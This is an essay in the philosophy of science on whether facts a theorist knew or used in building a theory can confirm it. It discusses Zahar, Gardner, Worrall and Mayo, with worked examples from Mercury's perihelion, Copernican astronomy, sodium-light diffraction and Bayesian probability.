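By Zahar's criterion, the Michelson–Morley result gives no support to the contraction hypothesis, because Lorentz devised the hypothesis to explain it. Whether the result supports special relativity is less clear. Holton's evidence that the experiment played only a small part in Einstein's work suggests that it does. But Einstein's 1905 paper opens by mentioning failed attempts to detect the earth's motion, and MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* notes that in a 1922 talk in Japan he seemed to acknowledge that the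 experiment had been important to him. Zahar himself attributed the early superiority of Einstein's programme to its greater heuristic power, which he argued gave Max Planck and Hermann Minkowski good reason to join it. As Carrier reports, the programme had not yet led to any facts that were novel in Zahar's sense, though Mercury's orbit later seemed to provide one.

### Mercury

Mercury moves in an ellipse, and the ellipse itself slowly turns. Its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, advances by about 550 arcseconds a century, according to *The Einstein–Besso Manuscript* (2022). (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) The pull of the other planets explains most of this advance, but about 43 arcseconds remain. General relativity adds to the Newtonian motion an advance in each orbit of

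6πm / L radians,

where L, a measure of the size of the orbit, is about 55.4 million kilometres, and m, the sun's mass expressed as a length, is about 1.475 kilometres. This comes to 0.1034 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 42.9 arcseconds. Astronomers already knew the sun's mass and the size of the orbit, so Einstein had no quantity left to adjust.

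In an essay on Copernicus that he wrote with Zahar, Lakatos claimed that Mercury's perihelion "played no role whatsoever" in Einstein's original design. He added that the solution was an unexpected present from the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild. But Einstein did the calculation without Schwarzschild's help and presented it to the Prussian Academy on 18 November 1915. Schwarzschild sent him an exact solution of the equations about a month later, after studying Einstein's paper.

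Mercury did play a role. In December 1907, when Einstein had just begun to work seriously on gravitation, he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain the still unexplained changes in Mercury's perihelion, but added that so far it did not seem to work. According to the Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*, he did not mention the anomaly again in his publications or surviving letters until late 1915. One might infer that he had lost interest.

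The manuscript shows that he had not. In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, a forerunner of general relativity that Einstein had developed with Marcel Grossmann. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn 2021) reconstructs their calculation. Einstein worked out the sun's gravitational field by successive approximations. Besso then derived an equation for a planet's path in that field, and Einstein used it to find the angle through which the planet travels between its nearest and farthest points from the sun. In a fixed ellipse this angle is exactly 180 degrees, and any excess means the ellipse is turning.

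Einstein and Besso's first result was 1,821 arcseconds a century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets together. Einstein wrote beside it that he had checked it independently. But they had calculated the sun's mass using a figure for the earth's volume that was ten times too large, which made the sun's mass ten times too large as well. Because the formula squares the mass, the result was a hundred times too large. The correct figure was 18 arcseconds, less than half of the missing 43. They looked for the other 25 or so in further effects, such as the sun's rotation, but the effect of the rotation was far too small and in the wrong direction.

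Einstein did not publish the result, and he kept working on the theory for another two years. In August 1913 he told the astronomer Freundlich that observations at the next eclipse would have to decide between his theory and a rival by Gunnar Nordström, since theoretical argument could not. Early in 1914 he gave the calculations to Besso and urged him to finish them, but in December, before Besso had done so, Johannes Droste reported that the theory yielded only 18 arcseconds. Janssen and Renn think that Einstein behaved rationally. An advance of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory, but 18 was only disappointing, since something else might have caused the rest.

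Einstein judged the failure more severely once he had a better theory. On 28 November 1915 he wrote to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had realised his old equations were untenable, for three reasons. The equations did not hold for a rotating system, they gave Mercury an advance of 18 arcseconds instead of 45 ± 5 (the observed value he used), and an argument he had thought singled them out did not do so. In January 1916 he told Lorentz that the failure with Mercury had been one of his reasons for abandoning the theory.

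Einstein's later remarks suggest otherwise. *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), which he published with Leopold Infeld, states that general relativity developed "without any attention to this special problem". That cannot be right, and MathPages suggests that the error is Infeld's, since Einstein contributed little to the writing. In 1952 Einstein told the physicist Max Born that the equations would be convincing even without light bending, Mercury's orbit or the redshift. Mercury quite possibly never mattered much to him as a reason for believing the theory, but it would still be part of his problem-situation.

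Some physicists still regarded Mercury's orbit as a problem after the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed in 1906 that matter near the sun causes the extra advance. Henri Poincaré treated the advance as unexplained in 1908, and Walter Ritz wrote in 1909 that a new theory would have to explain it. When Freundlich attacked Seeliger's hypothesis in print, Einstein remarked that he was forcing an open door. This evidence counts against defending Zahar by arguing that physicists did not see the orbit as a problem, although the historian N. T. Roseveare thinks they took Seeliger's explanation seriously enough to stop looking for another.

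Scholars obtained a copy of the Einstein–Besso manuscript only in the late 1980s, so Zahar could not have known of it. He could have known of the letters, since a biography had quoted the one to Habicht in 1956 and the one to Sommerfeld appeared in a 1968 edition. Einstein wanted to explain Mercury's orbit in 1907, tried to do so in 1913 and counted the failure against his theory in 1915. By the wording of Zahar's definition, the fact belonged to the problem-situation and was not novel.

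### Gardner's distinction

In 1982 Gardner pointed out that Zahar's definition and his main example express different ideas. The definition concerns the problem a theorist is trying to solve, but Zahar's discussion of Mercury relied on the claim that Einstein had not used Mercury's known behaviour in constructing the theory. Gardner called the first idea *problem-novelty* and the second *use-novelty*.

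Mercury's orbit is not problem-novel, but it may be use-novel. Einstein arrived at his equations mainly by demanding that they hold in every coordinate system, conserve energy and momentum, and agree with Newton's theory for weak fields. He calculated Mercury's motion a week before he found their final form. The term he added that week has no effect in the empty space around the sun, so he cannot have chosen it to fit Mercury. Still, the 18 arcseconds had helped turn him against the *Entwurf* theory, and Janssen and Renn find that the new calculation freed him from a mistaken assumption about weak gravitational fields. Whether the orbit is use-novel therefore depends on whether rejecting one theory partly because of a fact counts as using that fact to build the next. This makes no difference on Zahar's definition, because the fact was part of the problem either way.

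Bohr may have built his theory with the help of a fact that lay outside his original problem. He did not set out to explain the spectrum of hydrogen, but he later said that everything became clear to him as soon as he saw Balmer's formula. One could reply that the formula became part of his problem when he saw it, but then Zahar's definition would have to specify when a problem-situation is complete, and Zahar did not do this.

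### Copernicus and retrograde motion

Over months, the planets drift eastward against the stars. From time to time each one stops, moves backwards for weeks or months, and then resumes its course. Ptolemy explained this *retrograde motion* in the second century AD by placing each planet on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around the earth on a larger one. If the small circle turns fast enough, the planet will sometimes move backwards as seen from the earth. Copernicus's explanation, published in 1543, was that the earth circles the sun along with the other planets. When the earth overtakes Mars, Mars appears to move backwards against the stars.

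Temporal novelty implies, awkwardly, that Copernicus's programme became a scientific success only at about the time its best supporters abandoned it. His arrangement of the planets implies that Venus has phases like the moon, but astronomers could confirm this only with the telescope. Lakatos and Zahar date the confirmation to 1616, although Galileo saw the phases in 1610. Until then the theory had no confirmed new fact to its credit, and by then Kepler and Galileo were already replacing Copernicus's circles with a new physics.

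Lakatos and Zahar replied that Copernicus had support from known facts all along. His rough model, in which the planets move on circles around the sun and take longer the farther out they are, implies that planets show retrograde motion. It also implies that Mercury and Venus always stay close to the sun in the sky, since their orbits lie inside the earth's. Ptolemy could reproduce this only by stipulating that the centre of Venus's epicycle stays in line with the earth and the sun.

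The model also connects facts that have no connection in Ptolemy's system. Let T be the time in years that a planet takes to circle the sun, and t the time between two of its retrograde motions. Then

1/T = 1 + 1/t for planets inside the earth's orbit, and

1/T = 1 − 1/t for planets outside it.

Since 1/T is positive, t must be greater than one for the outer planets. A planet that can appear opposite the sun in the sky must therefore go more than a year between retrograde motions, as Mars, Jupiter and Saturn do. For Mars the interval is 2.14 years, which implies that it orbits the sun in 1.88 years.

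Lakatos and Zahar also found Ptolemy's system ad hoc₃. Ancient astronomers held the principle that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles. To fit the observations, Ptolemy introduced the *equant*, a point away from the centre of the circle from which the motion looks uniform, although the speed along the circle varies. At best, this satisfied the wording of the principle but not its intent. Copernicus did without equants and needed about as many circles as Ptolemy.

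But astronomers had been trying to explain retrograde motion for nearly two thousand years, and Copernicus was trying to explain it too. By Zahar's definition, it therefore belonged to Copernicus's problem-situation. Lakatos and Zahar tried to show its force as evidence with a thought experiment. Two astronomers in Poland in 1520 know that the planets move periodically, but the skies there are so cloudy that nobody has established that planets ever move backwards. One astronomer proposes that the planets move in simple circles around the sun, and the other that they move in simple circles around the earth. Observers on the Mediterranean then report retrograde motion, which confirms the sun-centred model and refutes its rival.

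Neil Thomason objected in 1992 that this is fictional history, and that Zahar's criterion gives quite different results when applied to what happened. The real Copernicus knew about retrograde motion and wanted to explain it. His imaginary opponent is more like Eudoxus, who used nested spheres centred on the earth in the fourth century BC, than like Ptolemy, whose theory already yielded retrograde motion. Thomason also complained that Lakatos and Zahar had ignored Tycho Brahe, who had the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, and had not looked for facts that would be novel for earth-centred theories. He did credit Copernicus with some novel facts, which nobody had thought obviously relevant to the layout of the cosmos. Venus has a longer backward arc than Mercury, and among the outer planets the arc is longest for Mars and shortest for Saturn.

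Vincenzo Crupi defends Lakatos and Zahar's conclusion in a chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes*, a volume that Frigg, Alexander and colleagues (2025) edited. He does so by giving up the problem-situation. On his criterion, an observable fact F strongly confirms a theory T if there is another observable fact E such that

(a) T and E together imply F,

(b) T alone does not imply F, and

(c) neither of the two facts implies the other or rules it out.

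What the theorist knew or wanted to explain doesn't matter. The advance of Mercury's perihelion passes this test because general relativity implies it only in combination with other facts about the solar system.

To apply the test to Copernicus, Crupi compares the core claims of the two theories. One fact to be explained is that Mars moves backwards only around the time when it is opposite the sun in the sky. Astronomers also sometimes see Mars at a right angle to the sun. Given Copernicus's core, this second observation implies that Mars lies outside the earth's orbit. The earth must then overtake Mars by passing between it and the sun, which is when Mars stands opposite the sun. The Ptolemaic core implies only that Mars goes around a stationary earth on some combination of circles, and adding the observation does not determine where Mars will turn back. A Ptolemaic astronomer can choose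 sizes and speeds for the circles that give the right answer, but then the fact follows from the theory alone and condition (b) fails. Crupi obtains the same result for nine facts, including the arcs that Thomason accepted. He also mentions a fact that would strongly support both theories. Each implies that the sunlit part of Mars grows before opposition and shrinks afterwards, though perhaps nobody observed this before modern times.

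Tycho's system remains a difficulty. Crupi treats it as a version of Ptolemy's, because moving the sun to the centre of the epicycles of Mercury and Venus turns one into the other without changing any planet's path around the earth. This is the least convincing part of his argument. Suppose instead that the core of Tycho's theory is that the planets circle the sun, in order of their periods, while the sun circles the earth. The planets then move relative to the earth just as they do in Copernicus's model, and the nine facts follow in the same way. The facts would favour both theories over Ptolemy's but would not favour either over the other. Thomason thought that most of the trouble with the Copernican case came from having to say where one research programme ends and another begins.

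Some evidence suggests that astronomers at the time reasoned as Crupi does. In 1581 the Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius dismissed Copernicus's success because an ingenious person can derive true conclusions from false premises. Kepler answered this kind of objection in 1596. He argued that someone who places the sun at the centre can "infer one phenomenon from another", and he took this as a sign that the theory was true. In 1614 Galileo wrote that Tycho's system had the same great difficulties that had led him to leave Ptolemy's. But Kepler and Galileo were exceptions. Carrier notes that astronomers did not convert in large numbers before the discovery of the phases of Venus.

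Crupi also raises a problem for his own position. Aristarchus of Samos had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, when astronomers already knew these facts, and according to most historians few people followed him. If the facts were strong evidence for the theory in 1543, they should have been in his time too. Crupi favours an answer from the physicist and historian Lucio Russo, who argues from scattered passages in Roman writers that later Greek astronomers did develop the theory. In one such passage, Seneca reports the view that planets only seem to go backwards, as a ship under full sail can seem to stand still. Crupi admits that this account is far from mainstream in the history of science. Lakatos replies, less speculatively, that scientists do not automatically accept the better-supported theory. Greek astronomers also had reasons from physics for thinking that the earth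 stands still, and the retrograde motion of the planets was no evidence against those reasons.

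## Must the fact have gone unused when the theory was built?

John Worrall, who also worked with Lakatos, had separated the two ideas in Zahar's paper four years before Gardner named them. In a 1978 paper that Mayo quotes, he proposed to ask whether the theorist used a fact to construct the theory, instead of whether the theorist devised the theory to explain it. On his criterion, a fact e supports a theory T if and only if

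(i) T implies e, and

(ii) the theorist did not use e in constructing T.

It makes no difference when anyone discovered e, or how badly the theorist wanted to explain it.

Alan Musgrave complained in 1974 that Zahar's criterion makes support depend on the person. If two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, a fact might support the theory when one of them proposes it but not when the other does. Worrall accepted that support depends on the route, but he thought one can describe the route objectively. In 1985 he conceded that bringing in the route threatens to make confirmation "dangerously unclear and subjectivist". He granted that his position depends on whether historians can find out from documents, notes and letters how a theory came about.

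Worrall cares about the route because it is too easy to make a theory imply the right facts. In a 2002 passage quoted in Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation*, he points out that any core idea can be built into some system of assumptions with the right consequences. If support required nothing more, evidence could never favour one core idea over another. In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) gives the example of Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that a piece of Jupiter had broken off and passed close to the earth several times before becoming the planet Venus. Velikovsky used these encounters to explain the parting of the Red Sea and other events in the Old Testament. Other peoples who kept written records should then have recorded similar catastrophes, but several had not. Velikovsky replied that those peoples had found the events so terrible that they suffered collective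 amnesia, and he identified the forgetful peoples by checking which ones had recorded no such catastrophes. His amended theory implies exactly the gaps that historians find, but he could have made it imply any other gaps in the same way.

### Sodium light through one slit and two

Scientists also use data to fill in details that respectable theories leave open. Worrall's standard example is a mid-nineteenth-century physicist who accepts that light consists of waves. She cannot derive the wavelength of a sodium lamp's yellow light from the theory and is unlikely to guess it, so she measures it.

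She shines the light through two narrow slits onto a screen and sees bright fringes. The central fringe is equally far from both slits, so the waves arrive there in step. At the next bright fringe, the light from one slit has travelled exactly one wavelength further than the light from the other. If d is the distance between the slits, D the distance to the screen and X the distance from the central fringe to the next one, then, with a couple of idealisations, the wavelength is

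λ = dX / √(X² + D²).

Suppose the slits are 0.5 mm apart and the screen is 1 m away. She finds the fringes are about 1.18 mm apart, or 1.178 mm when measured more carefully. The formula gives a wavelength of 0.000589 mm, or 589 nanometres.

She has now used the spacing of the fringes to work out the wavelength. If the spacing had been 1.4 mm, she would have concluded that the wavelength was 700 nanometres, and the wave theory would have fitted just as well. By Worrall's criterion, the spacing therefore does not support the theory.

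Next she replaces the two slits with a single slit of width a = 0.1 mm. The theory implies a broad bright band with a dark line on each side. To find the dark lines, imagine dividing the slit into an upper and a lower half. In a direction where light from the top edge travels one wavelength further than light from the bottom edge, or one wavelength less, each point in the upper half has a partner in the lower half whose light is half a wavelength out of step. The two cancel, and so does every other such pair. At these small angles, the distance from the centre of the band to the first dark line is

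Y = λD / a = 0.000589 × 1000 / 0.1 = 5.89 mm.

She did not use this result, and she has nothing left to adjust if the prediction turns out wrong. An error of 0.01 mm in measuring the fringes would change the wavelength by 5 nanometres and move the predicted dark lines by only 0.05 mm. If the lines were at 7 mm, the single-slit pattern would imply a wavelength of 700 nanometres and the two-slit pattern one of 589, but the lamp's light cannot have both wavelengths.

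The prediction is just as use-novel if she has known for years where the dark lines fall, provided that she did not use them to choose the wavelength. She could also have started with the single slit, obtained 589 nanometres from the dark lines, and predicted the spacing of the two-slit fringes. The two results would then have exchanged roles. But in either order she uses one result and gets the other without further adjustment, because the wave theory connects the two whatever the wavelength is. For small angles X = λD/d, so

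Y / X = d / a = 5.

The dark lines must be five times as far from the centre as the first fringe. Worrall concludes that the order makes no difference when we judge the theory.

Supporters of the rival particle theory suggested that the edges of obstacles exert a force on passing particles. In principle, they could have written down a force that attracts at some distances and repels at others, with enough free parameters to match any finite set of fringes. They never managed this, but if they had, they would have needed both the two-slit fringes and the single-slit band to set the parameters, so neither result would have been use-novel for their theory.

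### A bulge in the sun

Astronomers of the late nineteenth century could have explained the extra advance of Mercury's perihelion in a similar way. Howson contrasts general relativity, which yields the 43 arcseconds a century without adjustment, with a Newtonian theory in which the sun bulges at its equator by just enough to produce it. According to Mayo, in 1978 Worrall also used a Newtonian explanation of Mercury's orbit to show how a theorist can fix a parameter from the data.

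If the sun were a perfect sphere, it would attract the planets as though all its mass were at its centre. Extra mass around the equator makes the pull on a nearby planet slightly stronger than this, and the planet's ellipse slowly turns. For a planet that circles close to the plane of the sun's equator, the advance in each orbit is approximately

3πJ(R/L)² radians,

where R is the sun's radius, L is the measure of the orbit's size that also appears in Einstein's formula, and J is a number that expresses the size of the bulge. Newton's laws do not fix J. If we set it at about 0.00034, the formula gives Mercury 43 arcseconds a century. If the anomaly had been 20 arcseconds, we could have set J at less than half that value. The corresponding quantity in Einstein's formula, the sun's mass, was not free in this way.

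The Newtonian theory still makes predictions once J is fixed. The effect of a bulge weakens more quickly with distance than the relativistic effect does. For Venus, the bulge that would explain Mercury's orbit gives an advance of about 4.4 arcseconds a century, whereas relativity gives 8.6. Venus's orbit is so nearly circular that its perihelion is hard to locate, but modern observations agree with relativity. Physicists have also measured J, and it is less than a thousandth of the value needed.

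If J had been large enough, an astronomer could have measured the bulge by observing the sun and then calculated Mercury's advance from it. The theory would have had the same equations and the same value of J, but the advance would have been use-novel because the value came from observing the sun. So the finished equations alone don't show whether someone used a fact to build the theory, although they do show whether they contain a parameter that could have been set from it.

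### What counts as use

The clearest way to use a fact in building a theory is to fix a free parameter with it. Scientists call this calibration when they do it to a model, and Steele and Werndl (2018) discuss a case from climate science in *Model-selection theory*. What the fact fills in need not be a number, as Velikovsky's theory shows. Mayo also counts it as use when someone adds an exception after a failure. She imagines a psychic who claims to see drawings in sealed envelopes, fails in front of scientists, and then explains that the power does not work when sceptics are watching.

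Scientists can also use a fact to choose between existing theories. Mayo's (2014) definition of double use covers this case because it includes data used "to construct or select" a hypothesis. Fresnel and his colleagues originally thought that light waves vibrate along their direction of travel, as sound does. Fresnel and Arago then used crystal plates to polarise the light from two slits in opposite ways, and the fringes disappeared. If the original theory were right, the waves from the two slits would vibrate along almost the same line and should still be able to cancel each other. But if light vibrates across its direction of travel, one beam can vibrate up and down while the other vibrates from side to side, so they cannot cancel. Worrall says that this result more or less forced wave theorists to adopt sideways vibration, and he counts it as used. The revised theory also predicted results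 that nobody had used to revise it. The mathematician William Rowan Hamilton later derived from it how light should behave in certain crystals, and Humphrey Lloyd confirmed this by experiment.

Choosing between two candidates gives a theorist less freedom than adjusting a number, since both candidates may fail to fit the data. With a thousand candidates, the difference almost disappears. Worrall's criterion depends only on whether the theorist used the fact, so it treats choosing between two candidates the same as adjusting a number, although a match is much easier to arrange by adjusting a number.

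It is harder to decide whether a theorist has used a fact that merely stopped him from proposing certain theories. Ronald Giere thinks he has used it if he would not have proposed any theory that failed to accommodate it. Giere and Worrall therefore disagree about Fresnel. Fresnel made 125 measurements of the fringes outside the shadow of a straight edge, and his theory was right to within a hundredth of a millimetre in 115 of them. The largest error was five hundredths. Worrall holds that Fresnel did not use these fringes to construct his theory. Douglas and Magnus explain that only the wavelength remained to be fixed, and that once Fresnel had it he could calculate the fringes for any arrangement. Giere replies that Fresnel knew that straight edges produce fringes and would not have proposed a theory that failed to account for them.

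If Giere is right, nearly every relevant fact that a careful theorist knows will count as used, because careful theorists seldom publish theories they know good data contradict. Use-novelty would then hardly differ from Gardner's test of what the theorist knew. But if using a fact as a constraint never counts as using it to build a theory, a theorist can privately invent a hundred theories, discard the ninety-nine that disagree with the fact, and claim that he did not use it to build the remaining one. It seems best to ask how much the constraint ruled out. Fresnel knew that there were fringes, which ruled out theories without them, but he could not have worked out their positions to a hundredth of a millimetre from that.

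This answer requires us to describe the fact precisely. The wave theorist with the sodium lamp used one distance, 1.178 mm. She did not use the fact that the second fringe is about as far from the first as the first is from the centre, or that the spacing doubles when she moves the screen to 2 m. If we call all three facts "the two-slit result", we will wrongly say that she used them all.

A fact can also suggest the core idea of a theory. Einstein arrived at the idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration by thinking about why all bodies fall at the same rate. He built this fact into general relativity, so the theory could hardly have implied anything else, and it is natural to say that he used the fact. But a fact may prompt an idea without becoming part of it. Someone might watch ripples cross on a pond and wonder whether light does the same. The ripples would then be part of the wave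 theory's history, but they would not determine anything it implies about ripples or light. Worrall's phrase "used in the construction" does not clearly distinguish these cases. His examples suggest that a fact counts as used only if the theorist relied on it to settle some part of the theory's content.

On that reading, a theorist who finishes a theory and then compares it with a known fact has not used the fact, as long as the theory stays the same. If the comparison fails and the theorist revises the theory to fit, the fact counts as used for the revised version. Knowing a fact while working on something else does not count as using it.

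### Known, part of the problem, or used

Philosophers often fail to distinguish whether a theorist knew a fact, whether it was part of the problem, and whether the theorist used it, because the answer to all three questions is frequently yes. But on Thomason's account, the lengths of the planets' backward arcs were known and yet were not part of the problem Copernicus was working on. A fact can also be part of the problem before anyone knows it, as when a theorist sets out to predict a quantity that nobody has measured.

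A theorist can know a fact without using it. In the sodium lamp example, the physicist already knows the single-slit result but calculates the wavelength from the two-slit result. Using a fact without knowing it is nearly impossible. The closest case is the imaginary Newtonian who adjusts his assumptions about the sun's atmosphere to match Einstein's figure for the bending of starlight, but he uses Einstein's prediction rather than the observation.

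The difference between being part of the problem and being used matters most for comparing Zahar with Worrall. Suppose the physicist's only aim is to explain the single-slit band, and she turns to the two-slit experiment only to get the wavelength. The band is her whole problem, but she hasn't used it to build the theory. She has used the two-slit spacing, which is outside the problem unless we stretch the problem to include everything she needs to solve it. By the wording of Zahar's definition, the spacing is novel and the band is not, even though the theory could easily have got the band wrong and was certain to get the spacing right.

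Worrall's verdicts are more plausible here. Balmer's formula may have been like the two-slit spacing, in that it lay outside Bohr's original problem but he still used it. Mercury's orbit may have been like the band for Einstein.

### How to find out

Worrall now puts less weight on personal documents than he did in 1985. He says that in the mature sciences the way a theory is constructed "is not a personal notion", and that nobody needs to search a scientist's diaries to discover it. A research programme either gives a reason for a parameter's value or it does not. The wave theory gave nobody in the nineteenth century a reason to expect sodium light to have a wavelength of 589 nanometres, so anyone who reached that figure systematically must have taken it from an experiment.

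Peter Urbach raised the case of a scientist who guesses the right value. She has not used the fringe spacing, so by the 1978 wording the spacing supports her theory but not that of a colleague who measured it. Worrall answers that we are judging theories within research programmes, not the people who propose them, and that a lucky guess doesn't show that the wave theory itself determines the value. The answer is sensible, but it changes the question from what the theorist did to what the theory leaves open. This comes close to essential use-novelty, which depends only on whether someone could have reached the theory without the fact.

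A published derivation is usually the best place to start when finding out whether an author actually used the fact to build the theory. It shows which quantities the author took from observation and which follow from the theory. Worrall wrote in 1989 that Fresnel's prize essay is enough to answer the question for his theory of diffraction, and that we need to know nothing about Fresnel's psyche. But scientists often tidy up their reasoning for publication. A derivation that doesn't use the fact proves that the result can be reached without it, though the author may have used it originally.

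The data an author cites can help show whether a fact was used to build a theory. If a paper takes the wavelength from a table of two-slit measurements, the author has used those measurements. Even without a citation, a theory that reproduces the errors in a particular set of data was probably fitted to it. Conversely, Einstein took the observed advance of Mercury's perihelion to be 45 arcseconds, give or take 5, and his theory gave 43. If he had been free to tune the result, he would presumably have aimed for 45.

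Notebooks and letters can show that a theorist used a fact even when the published paper hides it. The Einstein–Besso manuscript, for example, contains calculations that Einstein never published. It is much harder to prove from such documents that a theorist did not use a fact, because pages go missing and people do not write down everything that influences them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why Gardner fell back on asking what the theorist knew. Someone who knows a result may tailor a theory to it without noticing, and then neither the notebooks nor an honest recollection will reveal it.

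Douglas and Magnus think we can establish use-novelty for known and obviously relevant facts only if the theory has clear parameters and a clear mathematical structure. The sodium example meets this condition, since the wavelength is the only gap and we can see what filled it. A theory stated in words may have gaps that nobody has listed, and its author can fill them by choosing how to interpret a term or which cases to set aside. For such theories, they recommend looking for facts that were unknown at the time. If it is unclear whether a known fact was used, they suggest treating it as accommodated and asking how much support it then gives.

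## Can a fact used to build a theory still support it?

Under Worrall's 1978 criterion, a theory gets no support from the facts used to build it. Philosophers call this claim the *null support thesis*, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howson traced it to Bacon and Descartes. It is stronger than predictivism, the view that a used fact only counts for less. Giere defended the thesis in 1984. He argued that if a scientist builds known facts into a hypothesis, those facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so their agreement with it is no evidence that it is true.

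Howson objected that Giere had confused an experiment with its result. An experiment can turn out in several ways, so we can ask beforehand how likely it is to refute a hypothesis. But a definite result either conflicts with a definite hypothesis or doesn't, however the scientist arrived at the hypothesis.

Howson also gave a counterexample. An urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone repeatedly draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back. Suppose that 620 of 1,000 draws are black. Standard statistics then gives the share of black tickets as 0.62, give or take 0.03, using a method whose range includes the true share about 95 times in 100. This hypothesis comes entirely from the draws, and the draws are also very good evidence for it.

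Mayo gives an even simpler counterexample. She averages her logic students' scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, gets 1121, and hypothesizes that the class average is 1121. She used every score to construct this hypothesis, yet no further test could support it better than those scores do.

### Two ways for a fit to be guaranteed

Mayo thinks Giere's argument depends on an ambiguity in his claim that a hypothesis built from the data will fit them no matter what. This could mean that the hypothesis will fit whatever the data turn out to be, or that it will fit whether or not it is true. The first reading is correct for the class average, since any set of scores would have led her to an average that fits them. The second is false, because if the class average were really 1100, her method would not have led her to the hypothesis that it is 1121.

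The urn example is similar, except that the method can give a wrong answer. The statistician would have proposed a range that fit the draws, whatever they were. But if half the tickets were black, the chance of drawing 620 or more black tickets in 1,000 would be less than one in a trillion. Mayo holds that data support a hypothesis if the hypothesis has passed a *severe test*, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Both the class average and the urn estimate meet this standard.

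Mayo's psychic, who explains a failure by saying that sceptics were watching, does not meet this standard, because the excuse would fit the failure just as well if the psychic had no powers. Mayo also rejects a way of using data that is common in statistics. In 1959 Leslie Kish described a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. But if researchers test 100 unrelated pairs and accept any correlation that chance would produce only one time in twenty, they should expect about five false discoveries. Someone who then proposes a hypothesis for each of those five is using a method that would probably produce hypotheses even if no real connection existed.

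Mayo also applies the distinction to the 1919 eclipse. The expedition to Sobral in Brazil produced one set of results that agreed with Einstein's figure for the bending of starlight and another that appeared to contradict it. The astronomers discarded the second set because they concluded that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo argues that the evidence severely tested the claim that these results were unreliable, even though the claim looks like an excuse made up to save the theory. Robert Hudson disputes this on historical grounds, and holds that there is some reason, though not a conclusive one, to distrust a hypothesis constructed from the data.

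### Worrall's two kinds of support

By 2006 Worrall had given up the null support thesis in its simple form. He accepted that used data give good support in the urn and class average cases, but denied that these cases are typical of science, because nobody doubts the assumptions behind them. The link between individual scores and their average is arithmetic, and we take for granted that no demon is changing the tickets between draws. He would not call the calculation of the average a test, since it could not have refuted the hypothesis it produced.

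Mayo can reply that the calculation would have given a different number if the average had been different. Worrall's sodium-light example is a stronger objection. In it, the physicist uses the spacing of the two-slit fringes to find the wavelength. With that wavelength filled in, the physicist's theory was bound to match the spacing even if light does not consist of waves, so by Mayo's standard the spacing is not a severe test of the theory.

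Worrall therefore distinguishes two kinds of support. A fact gives *conditional confirmation* to a specific version of a theory if it shows that anyone who accepts the theory's core should accept that version. The fringe spacing conditionally confirms that sodium light is a wave of length 589 nanometres, but gives someone who doubts that light is a wave no reason to believe it is. A fact gives *unconditional confirmation*, which supports the core as well, if the specific version implies the fact and the theorist did not need the fact to get from the core to that version.

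Worrall illustrates this with a defence of creationism that he credits to Gosse. Someone who believes that God created the world in 4004 BC can say that God put patterns resembling skeletons into the rocks. For someone who already holds this belief, the fossils are an excellent reason to accept this version of it, but they are no reason to accept the belief itself. Worrall says the same about the fringe spacing and the wave theory. But physicists had other evidence that light is a wave, so they could accept the specific version of the theory unconditionally.

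The discovery of Neptune shows how a theory can receive both kinds of support. Uranus did not follow the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the theory was right and worked backwards to find what unknown planet could be pulling Uranus off course. The observations of Uranus gave only conditional support to their revised account of the solar system. The discovery of Neptune supported Newton's theory itself, because Adams and Le Verrier had not used any observation of Neptune as a planet.

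### The same point in probabilities

Suppose that a core C has a probability of 0.2 and leaves one quantity open. The quantity has ten possible values, all equally likely if C is true, so each of the ten specific versions starts with a probability of 0.02. A measurement then gives a result E, which follows from the fourth version, V, and contradicts the other nine. If C is false, E has a probability of 0.1. Before the measurement, the probability of E is

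P(E) = 0.02 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1.

After it, the probabilities of the specific version and of the core are

P(V | E) = 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 and

P(C | E) = 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2.

The specific version, V, is now ten times as probable, but the probability of the core, C, is unchanged. The measurement eliminated nine of the ten ways in which C could be true, and also nine-tenths of the probability that C is false. That leaves 0.02 for C being true and 0.08 for C being false, the same ratio of one to four as before. V has gained all the probability that the other nine versions lost, so it is now exactly as probable as C. E can raise the probability of C only if E is more probable when C is true than when C is false, and here its probability was 0.1 either way.

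Now let a second experiment give a result F, which V also implies and which has a probability of 0.1 if C is false, whatever E was. Nothing is left to adjust. The probability of the core rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71.

The single-slit result does this for the wave theory. The theorist could also have used F to fix the value and then predicted E, and the core would still have ended at 0.71. Worrall scores theories in a similar way. A theory that needs one of two results to set its parameter and then predicts the other without further adjustment scores one. A rival that has to accommodate both scores zero, and a theory that implied both without using either would score two.

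The calculation also shows where Worrall's rule is too strict. Suppose the core had given physicists some reason to expect the fourth value, so that V had half of the core's probability instead of a tenth. They would still have to measure the quantity to be sure, but the result E would raise the core's probability from 0.2 to about 0.56, because E would be five times as probable with the core as without it. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue more generally that a used fact can support a core if the core already made the values it picks out plausible.

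It can also do so if the core, even with its parameters adjusted, could not have fitted most other results. Steele and Werndl compare two families of models. In one, a quantity y depends on time t by a straight line, y = at + b, and in the other by a curve, y = at² + b. In both, a and b can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the measurements scatter randomly around the true value. To find how probable the data are on each core, one averages over its sixteen versions:

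P(E | core) = P(E | version 1) × P(version 1 | core) + … + P(E | version 16) × P(version 16 | core).

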